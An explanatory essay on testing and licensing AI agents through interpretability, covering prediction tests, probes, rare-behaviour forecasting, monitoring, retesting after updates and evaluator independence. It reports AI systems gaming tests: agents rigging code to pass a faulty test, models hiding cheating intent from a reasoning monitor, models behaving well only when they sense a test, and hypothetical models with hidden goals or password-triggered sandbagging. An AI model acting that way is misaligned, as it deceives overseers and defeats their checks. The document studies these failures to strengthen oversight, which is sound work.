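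A blue team that passed such a test would show that it can find certain faults in that particular model, but it might still be unable to explain the model's behaviour. If the model reveals its goal when asked to write a user's message, the team can succeed without knowing anything about the computations that produced the goal. An auditing test can therefore supply some of the grounds for expecting an agent to be safe, but the developer would need another way to meet the demand for an explanation.

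## Testing whether internals predict behaviour

Auditing games mostly measure the auditors. A prediction test can be run on the very model that a developer wants to release, and it relies on a familiar sign of understanding, which is being able to say what a machine will do before it does it. The test might go like this:

1. An assessor writes situations that the model has never met and names a behaviour to watch for in each, such as entering a system after a website has forbidden it.
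2. A "records team" studies the model's past behaviour and forecasts how often the model will show each behaviour. An "internals team" does the same, with access to the same records and to the model's weights and activations.
3. Both teams register their forecasts before anyone runs the model in the new situations.
4. The assessor runs the model many times in each situation and scores the forecasts.

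A common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the observed rate, averaged over all situations. Lower is better. Suppose the agent ignores a ban in 40% of runs. A forecast of 10% has an error of (0.10 − 0.40)² = 0.09, and a forecast of 30% has an error of 0.01. The result of the test is

gain = Brier score of the records team − Brier score of the internals team

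which measures what looking inside contributed. Without the subtraction, a team could get an excellent score on a model that nearly always behaves well just by forecasting that it will behave well.

The gain also has to be larger than chance would produce. If the gain averages 0.02 and has a standard deviation of 0.1 between situations, the standard error of the average after *n* situations is 0.1/√*n*. The assessor therefore needs about 100 situations before the average is two standard errors above zero.

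### Turner's proposal

In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a stricter test with no baseline. A government would give the developer a few hundred new prompts for each attempt. Without running the model, the developer would have to predict the probabilities the model assigns to the next token after each prompt, with an average error below a fixed limit. Turner suggested giving extra weight to important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an agent. Developers could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems equally well, which would stop them from training a similar model and copying its answers.

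Turner thought developers could hardly predict a model in such detail without understanding it. The test would give companies a reason to build more predictable models and to pay for the research that makes prediction possible. Regulators could also use it to check a company's claim that a new model was only a slightly altered version of an approved one, because a model with a few well-understood changes should still be predictable. They wouldn't have to agree on a theory of how AI goes wrong.

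This test may be too hard for anyone to pass. Turner guessed that nobody could pass it without serious effort, even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million weights. His guess is plausible because ARC failed to explain a network of 432 weights, though ARC used a different standard. Turner was willing to start with a generous error limit and tighten it over time.

One commenter noted that a developer could pass by reliably predicting that its model will cause harm, and Turner agreed that the test measures predictability, not safety. Another suggested that a developer could train its model to act stupid unless the prompt starts with a secret string, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Turner was worried about this, but less worried about a developer making its model imitate simple word-pair statistics, because that would badly damage the model's performance.

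Hubinger objected more fundamentally that he saw no strong reason to believe that skill at predicting a model in tests carries over to the situations that matter. Suppose a superintelligent AI has a hidden goal and predicts web text almost perfectly because this serves the goal. Anyone with a good enough method of predicting web text can then forecast the AI's outputs without knowing about the goal. The forecasts stay accurate until the AI recognises a good opportunity to turn on its developers.

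In June 2023 Turner conceded the main point, retracting his claim that passing the test was sufficient for deploying a powerful model and describing the test as one tool among several. He still suspected that a model's exact probabilities reveal something about its internals, though he was unsure how much. He also suggested a harder version in which developers predict what the model will do after someone alters its activations, since knowledge of web text would help little with that.

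In March 2024 Turner withdrew his endorsement of the whole proposal, saying he had realised he didn't believe in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training to protect a hidden goal. Hubinger takes that danger seriously but thinks the proposed test would miss it.

Using the records team as a baseline answers part of Hubinger's objection, because skill at predicting web text gives the internals team no advantage if the records team has it too. But the baseline doesn't help with a situation that nobody can stage. The internals team could do much better than the records team in a hundred staged situations and still fail to predict the unstaged one that matters.

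### Whether internals improve the forecasts

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to running this test. The paper describes a program that looks for surprising behaviour in a model and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 11. When the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

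Each experiment of this kind yields a forecasting question about whether the edit would change the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved the rate by at most 15. A complete investigation costs about $1–2, so a regulator could afford thousands of questions.

The forecaster was Claude Opus 4.8, which read the original conversation. In some conditions, it could also query a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times to read the target's activations. None of these tools improved its forecasts. The researchers got the same result with two target models and with forecasters from three companies. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but it found no improvement.

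The tools influenced the forecasts, but misled the forecaster about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a causal link between them. For natural language autoencoders, the output included this link for just 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Similar tools have helped in some auditing games, perhaps because a planted objective often appears in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a conversation about a recipe. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the forecaster can already read.

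The result weakens the case for a prediction test, though it has limits. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations, so a forecaster with a circuit explanation might do better. They also barred forecasters from altering the prompt or the activations, because doing so would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well a perfect forecaster could do on these questions.

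Some other results are less encouraging than they look once compared with a baseline. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model trained to take on a new role, the "observer", in which it answers questions about its own conduct. Researchers measured the observer by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It scored 0.907 across five sets of tests, which included flattery, lying under pressure and cheating at programming. Two outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the model's weights helps a lot.

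However, a more capable outside model that had no such training and only read the transcripts scored 0.828, so the gain over the best available outsider was about 0.08. The gain disappeared when the observer and an outside monitor both reasoned before answering (0.823 against 0.822). The questions in these tests were also about what the model had already done. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to forecast the effects of prompt edits, and neither model forecast its own behaviour better than the other model did.

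*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) describes networks trained on 500,000 prompts to predict the average activations of the answer a model will write from its activations while reading the prompt. A probe applied to the predicted activations detected behaviours such as deception better than a probe applied directly to the prompt's activations, though some of the gains were small.

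The activations of an older model, Qwen2.5, predicted the activations of answers in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. Much of the signal may therefore come from the prompt rather than from anything specific to the model. A records team could get the same information by running a different model, so an assessor would have to let the team do that.

Baselines are often weaker than this. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that simple probes can predict how likely a model is to show a behaviour later. It compares the probes with random guesses and the dataset average, so it doesn't show whether they would beat someone who had read the model's past answers.

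### Probes and sparse autoencoders as detectors

Detecting something while it happens is easier than forecasting it, and simple probes can be very good at detection. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ordinary probes with probes built from sparse autoencoder features. They expected the autoencoder probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

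The probes had to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model complied. The researchers trained them on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding question in capital letters.

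The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seem to have lost useful information, because an ordinary probe's AUROC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04–0.05 when it used their reconstruction of the activations.

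The autoencoders also exposed a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two groups worked by responding to question marks, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before training the final probes, so the autoencoders account for some of the ordinary probe's success. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods could find flaws of this kind too.

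Other evidence also counts against sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues cite work on deceptive behaviour in which Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors at Apollo Research also found that ordinary probes beat autoencoder probes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The DeepMind team gave basic autoencoder research a lower priority after its own results.

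An assessor should interpret the figure of 0.999 cautiously, because it measures how well a probe recognises a user's bad intentions. Researchers have thousands of labelled examples of those, but no comparable collection of examples of agents actually deceiving their developers. Even a highly accurate probe doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does.

### Forecasting very rare behaviour

An agent that does something terrible once in a hundred million actions will probably look harmless in every test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating such a rate without waiting for the event. They ran language models with one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often each produced a particular token. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed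 each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few to see most of these events even once.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for having searched. If *p*(*x*) is the chance of input *x* under the original conditions and *q*(*x*) is its chance under the search, then

probability = average of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × [1 if *x* produces the token, otherwise 0]

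over inputs drawn from the search. The other approach works from activations. Its best version records the activations from *n* ordinary runs, splits each into two parts, and recombines every first part with every second part as though they were independent. This turns 65,536 real examples into more than 4 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but searching for inputs worked better than using the activations.

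Wu and Hilton remained interested in activations because a search for inputs that trigger a behaviour can fail completely. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of how often that hash will appear. A search would also fail on Hubinger's imagined model, whose trigger is the factors of RSA-2048. In principle, an estimate based on internals could assign a probability to behaviour that nobody knows how to trigger, but no such estimate exists for a realistic model.

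*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) improved the activation approach by breaking a rare event into more likely steps, such as treating a one-in-a-billion event as nine successive one-in-ten events. The program moves a set of activations step by step towards the region that produces the token and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier activation method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model.

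When underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates, the older method could score better because it tends to guess too high. A regulator who cares mainly about missed dangers might therefore prefer it, even though it is less accurate. A rule for scoring forecasts of rare harm has to specify how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. The experiments still involve tiny models and single tokens, which are very different from an agent carrying out a plan.

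The forecasts that work on commercial models don't use activations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that the model will respond harmfully to each test prompt. This probability can be tiny without being zero. They then measure how the highest *p* rises as they add more prompts. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln of the highest *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor.

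Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a *p* of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a *p* of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

Researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any of 90,000 requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many background instructions and multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with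 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. A developer would most want to forecast the cases where no tested instruction had made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases, the average error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

In a prediction test, the records team should use this method, and the internals team should have to predict more accurately than it does. The method is weak because it assumes that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of prompts, by a factor of up to 1,000. If a model's behaviour changed only in response to an unusual signal, there would be no trend to extrapolate.

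### Suppressing the sense of being tested

An assessor who can't set up the situation that matters might instead change how the model represents its situation. Anthropic tried this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the company found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. These features became active when the model processed a series of emails designed to elicit blackmail.

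The researchers then suppressed the model's sense of being tested by pushing its activations away from these features. According to the researcher Tim Hua, they also used directions found by comparing pairs of statements, one calling the scenario real and the other fiction. The model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, so its good behaviour in the original tests was partly a result of sensing that it was being tested.

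Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model with suppressed awareness still behaved at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better, so the increase was not alarming in itself. Anthropic didn't know how the effect worked, but noted that the model need not have been scheming, since recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles.

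However, when Anthropic used the features to predict whether the model would behave well in a particular run, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. Changing the activations showed that they influence behaviour, but reading them explained only a small part of why one run went well and another badly. A developer that can change a model's behaviour through its activations may therefore still fail a test that requires predicting behaviour from them.

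Hua (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, checked the method on a model whose behaviour in real use was already known. The model had learned to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. Suppressing its awareness of the test made it write code as it would in real use. The direction used to suppress that awareness came from the model before it had learned the habit. This is encouraging because an assessor would not need an example of the hidden behaviour to find the direction.

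The effects in later Claude models have been mixed. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that suppression made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the internals largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have been modest so far.

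Experiments like these could become part of a prediction test. The internals team would record beforehand how often it expects the agent to misbehave once the assessor has suppressed the agent's sense of being tested, similar to Turner's proposal for forecasts under altered activations. The assessor should also try random changes of the same size, to check whether any disturbance makes the agent behave worse. This partly answers Hubinger, but only for a model whose behaviour depends on whether it judges that it is being tested. Suppressing that judgement would not trigger misbehaviour in a model that waits for a particular password.

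### Monitoring millions of actions

Even a developer that can't forecast an agent's behaviour might catch bad actions as they happen. A probe takes so little compute that it can run on every action, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on activations in production. But harmful actions are so rare that false alarms far outnumber true ones.

Suppose agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

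| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful actions | 9 | 1 |
| 9,999,990 harmless actions | About 10,000 | About 9,990,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm takes a person five minutes to check, a day's alarms take more than 800 hours, which is a full working day for about 100 people. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

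A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find harmful actions near the top of a detector's ranking. A detector that scores every harmful action above 99.9% of harmless ones and below the remaining 0.1% has an AUROC of 0.999, about the same as DeepMind's probe. Yet on 10 million actions, it would score about 10,000 harmless ones above every harmful one, and reviewers working down from the top would have to check all of those before reaching the first harmful action.

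False alarms are more likely on long tasks. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company that halted the agent at every alarm would needlessly interrupt most tasks of this length.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a slower and more expensive monitor examines only the flagged actions, keeps 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 8 real alarms and 100 false ones would then remain, which a small team could review.

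Forecasting and monitoring therefore need separate measures of progress:

| | Forecasting before permission | Monitoring during use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision it supports | Whether to release the agent | Whether to stop an action |
| Main measure | Gain over a team that sees only past behaviour | Share of harmful actions caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as one in a million |
| Further measures | Accuracy on rarer behaviour and less familiar situations | Cost per action, and whether the alarm comes before the harm |
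| Evidence so far | No gain from three activation-reading tools (Karvonen and colleagues) | Near-perfect recognition of harmful requests (Smith and colleagues) |

Deciding whether to permit an agent mainly requires predicting its behaviour, because monitoring only allows a response once the agent is running. Monitoring could still justify permitting agents whose actions people can stop or undo in time.

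A monitor's false-alarm rate is fairly easy to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes 3 million harmless actions, or about seven hours of traffic at 10 million actions a day. The catch rate is much harder to establish, because harmful actions that the monitor misses raise no alarm, so nobody knows how many there were. The developer would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches. As in an auditing game, natural cases might not resemble the planted ones.

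## Faults that all three tests share

A monitor's catch rate describes one version of one model. If the developer trains that model further or gives it a new tool, the figure may no longer hold. The same is true of a circuit explanation, a clean audit or a run of good forecasts.

### A pass expires

Developers often change their models. They store the weights with fewer digits to make the models cheaper to run (quantisation), and they train them further on new examples (fine-tuning). In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how each kind of change affects probes. Duan trained the probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that were actually unsafe rather than just unsafe-sounding. Duan then altered the models in 12 ways without changing the probes.

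Quantisation did little damage, lowering a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by that much in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method, and in about 14% it ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. A drop of at least 0.05 occurred in 57% of the probes for personal information, compared with 8% of those for unsafe prompts. Retraining a probe on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the model, but fine-tuning had changed the pattern that the old probe was trained to detect.

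A probe can also fail when its AUROC hardly changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same while many more harmless prompts cross the cut-off.

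This also limits a repair that Duan recommends, which lines up the old and new activations without labelled examples. It succeeded on all 111 of the failed probes it was meant for, but success required recovering only half of the lost AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried this kind of repair, one version left the false-alarm rate well off target in every group they tested. Resetting the cut-off on a stored set of harmless prompts worked better. A retest should therefore measure the error rate at the pass mark.

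*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that probes trained on a base model keep working on its successors, even though the activations have rotated. But Tsatsos judged the probes by AUROC, and Shire and Kim report that the transferred probes flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful.

An update can also change what a model does with information that a probe still reads correctly. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes that read a text's authorship from the activations at the text itself carried over with little loss. But at the last position before the answer, the same information became harder to decode in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. A developer could therefore show that its agent still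 recognises a forbidden system after an update without showing that the agent still acts on that recognition.

Researchers know less about whether circuit explanations survive further training. Many of them are built from features learned from one version of the model. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training a language model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of its features, so a developer might only need to redo part of the work. But *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the original features of an image-and-text model effectively collapsed after ordinary fine-tuning. If that happened to an agent, the developer would have to start again, which would take hours or days per circuit.

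Forecasting tools also differ in how well they work on later versions of a model. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will do well on a task. One design, trained on an early version of a model, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version. Another fell from 0.67 to 0.56, which is not much better than guessing. An assessor could run this check on any forecasting tool before relying on it for a new version.

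Duan concludes that fine-tuning should trigger a new check by default. A rule for agents needs more triggers, because an agent can change while its weights stay the same:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Quantisation with no further training | Error rates at the pass mark |
| Any further training | The whole test on fresh material, after refitting the tools |
| A new tool, login or permission | The situations that the change makes possible, chosen by an adversary |
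| A longer memory or longer runs | Runs of the new length, with a full memory |
| New partner agents | Runs in a team of the intended size |
| Six months without any of these | A sample of the test, since websites and attackers change too |

The assessor should compare each new version with the version that last passed, not with the one just before it. Otherwise a developer could make a large change in twenty small steps and never trigger a retest. To get an exemption for a small change, a developer could be required to first predict what the change will do, as Turner suggested, and would lose the exemption if the prediction is wrong.

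### Training on the test

A retest is worth little if the developer has trained the new version to pass it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a tool flags misbehaviour and the developer penalises every flag during training, the training strengthens whatever reduces the number of flags. The score improves whether the model stops misbehaving or continues in a form that the tool misses.

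A 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, summarised in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), shows how this happens. A monitor that read a model's written reasoning could detect cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to. Later work found that penalising only the final actions can also teach concealment, and that this concealment carries over to new tasks.

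Tools that read a model's internals have the same weakness. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed probe moved the model's activations to the side of the boundary that the probe classifies as harmless. However, when the researchers refitted the probe after every update, the harmful signal stayed readable. A ban on all training with interpretability tools may therefore be unnecessary. The danger is that a developer trains with every tool and has none left to check the result.

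Developers can also train on a test without meaning to. If a company builds several versions and releases the one with the best audit, it has selected for whatever the audit misses. Suppose an audit catches a hidden objective 75% of the time, and a developer keeps resubmitting a model after changes that never remove the objective. If each audit is independent, the chance that the model gets through within five attempts is

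1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

so a pass on the fifth attempt should count for much less than a pass on the first. Public test material creates another leak, because it can end up in the training data of later models. Ajeya Cotra makes a related complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. A model that recognises tests, with or without mentioning it, is especially likely to learn good behaviour that is limited to tests.

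The remedy is to keep some tools out of training. Before training starts, the developer would register which tools it will use to train the model or to choose between versions. The assessor would keep at least one other tool in reserve, preferably one that works differently, along with unpublished situations and planted objectives. The developer would also have to report every failed attempt. But a developer can't repair a fault without learning something about it, and whatever it learns weakens that part of the test. The assessor would therefore need a steady supply of new material, which is especially laborious to produce for auditing games.

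### A model is not an agent

All three tests mostly examine a model, but the rule is meant to govern an agent. *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability*, a position paper by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that this gap is serious because circuit analysis and similar methods explain single outputs, while some failures come from how an agent's planning, tools, memory and partner agents interact over time. Its examples are tool misuse, coordination breakdowns, and goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its original goal.

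Zhu and colleagues' case study is a system that helps refer patients to palliative care, whose referrals begin to go wrong. No single output shows the fault, which comes from how the system weights the items in its memory and how one component hands the case to the next. They propose monitoring the agent's behaviour lightly throughout its use and investigating its internals, memory and coordination more deeply when something looks wrong. They want regulators to require evidence about the whole system, including a record of where each decision came from. Their argument rests on a worked example, and they do not measure how many failures this approach would catch. Raza, Radwan and colleagues agree in their survey of the field, *Transparency in Agentic AI* (2026), that existing methods are largely limited to isolated steps.

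In November 2026, Vaid, at Harvard Business School, reported evidence for one kind of interaction from 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid forbade the agents to rig their code to pass, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

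When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each submission in the record as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

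Memory also affected how often agents cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

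Even so, an error rate that looks tolerable in one agent may not be tolerable in a team. If one agent in 1,000 cheats unprompted, and each decides independently, the chance that a team of 256 contains at least one cheat is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 23%

and if an automatic check then accepts that cheat, many of the others may follow.

Yet Vaid's results also show why understanding each model is still worthwhile. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Cheating can't spread through a team of agents that never copy it, so a developer who knew this about the model would know a lot about the team. But the result may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

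How a model reacts to a teammate's cheat is a fact about the model, so its internals may help explain it. Vaid trained a probe on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect when the instructions permitted cheating. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is having explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, but the result fits the idea that the model treats acceptance as a kind of permission. A team that studied only lone agents would have had no reason to look for this.

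Understanding the model reduces the risk if assessors study it in the situations that tools, memory and other agents create. The assessor should test the complete agent as the developer intends to release it. The adversary who chooses the situations should also be allowed to put false entries in the agent's memory, return misleading results from its tools, and add a badly behaved agent to its team. The assessor and the adversary will still miss some combinations, so the developer should keep logs that let an investigator reconstruct who did what.

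### Who marks the test

Much of the evidence on all three tests comes from companies that studied their own models. Internal teams have an advantage because they know how the company trained the model and can search the training data. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team without that data failed. But internal teams also work for a company that wants to release the model, so they may interpret unclear results in its favor.

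Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that it matters when a company assesses its own models. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August edition. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. These reviews were not about interpretability, but a company that judges how well it understands its own agent faces the same temptation to be lenient.

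Outside auditors have less reason to be lenient, and they can apply one standard to several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A test of understanding would also require access to weights and activations. Outside auditors also depend on the company to tell them what exists, because they can't ask for a dataset or a failed experiment that nobody has mentioned.

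Embedded evaluators are meant to fill that gap by working inside the company with roughly an employee's access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for the law to provide for them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluators, six people from METR, started in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

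| | Internal team | Outside auditor | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can examine | Nearly everything | What the company supplies | Most internal systems, with agreed exceptions |
| Who controls publication | The company | The company, or the auditor subject to redactions | The evaluator, subject to redactions |
| Main threat to independence | Its employer wants to release the model | The company chose it and may not invite it back | The same, plus daily closeness to staff |

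Under one of the exceptions at Anthropic, METR's staff may not see the model's architecture, the plan of how its components connect. This could be a serious problem for a circuit test, because a circuit is a claim about those connections. An evaluator without the plan could run the developer's tools but would struggle to check them. An auditing or prediction test would suffer less, because the assessor can score a guess or a forecast without knowing the architecture.

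Redactions cause another difficulty. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project from the embedded team, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator, who has to decide whether the agent has passed.

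Some evaluators also have financial ties to AI companies. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, Accenture, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

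Dividing the work is probably safest. The developer would explain its agent, since it knows the most about it. An embedded evaluator would choose the behaviours, situations and planted objectives, keep the answers secret, and score the results. The regulator would appoint the evaluator, pay it from a levy on developers, and see all the evidence without redactions. Even an independent evaluator could offer only an opinion on whether a model might try to undermine human control, because, as Cotra warns, there are no settled methods for measuring this.

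Independent review also takes time. METR's assessment in the autumn drew on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data, and a company may fine-tune its model several times in that period. Embedded evaluators could at least automate the routine parts of a retest, run them inside the company after each change, and reserve slower investigations for changes that alter the test results.

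## Setting pass marks for different kinds of agent

A safety case links evidence, such as a detection rate, forecasts and circuit explanations, to a regulator's decision on whether to permit an agent. The UK AI Security Institute defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for an agent that writes code on an isolated computer therefore doesn't cover the same agent on the open web.

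### A safety case built on interpretability

Anthropic described what such a case might look like in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). ASL-4 was a level of risk that the company expected future models to reach. The post assumes a model that might be able to sabotage its developer's work and hide its abilities in tests. One of the sketches relies on interpretability. Its evidence is imaginary, because Anthropic described the experiments a developer would need to run and assumed that they went well:

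1. The developer trains a large set of features on every layer of the model and has a weaker, trusted model label them. Researchers then pick out the features related to sabotage, such as deception, and mark the most worrying ones, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan.
2. A program watches these features whenever the model runs. If one of the most worrying features becomes active, the program ends the session. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer goes back to a weaker model.
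3. The developer tells the model either that it is in a test or that nobody is watching, and adjusts features related to truth so that the model treats the statement as true. The model should behave equally well in both cases.
4. Researchers try the features on three deliberately misaligned models. The features must be active whenever these models misbehave and inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off must stop the misbehaviour.
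5. A red team that knows the procedure, but not the chosen features, tries to build a misaligned model that gets past it. The team must explain how such a model could plausibly arise in training.

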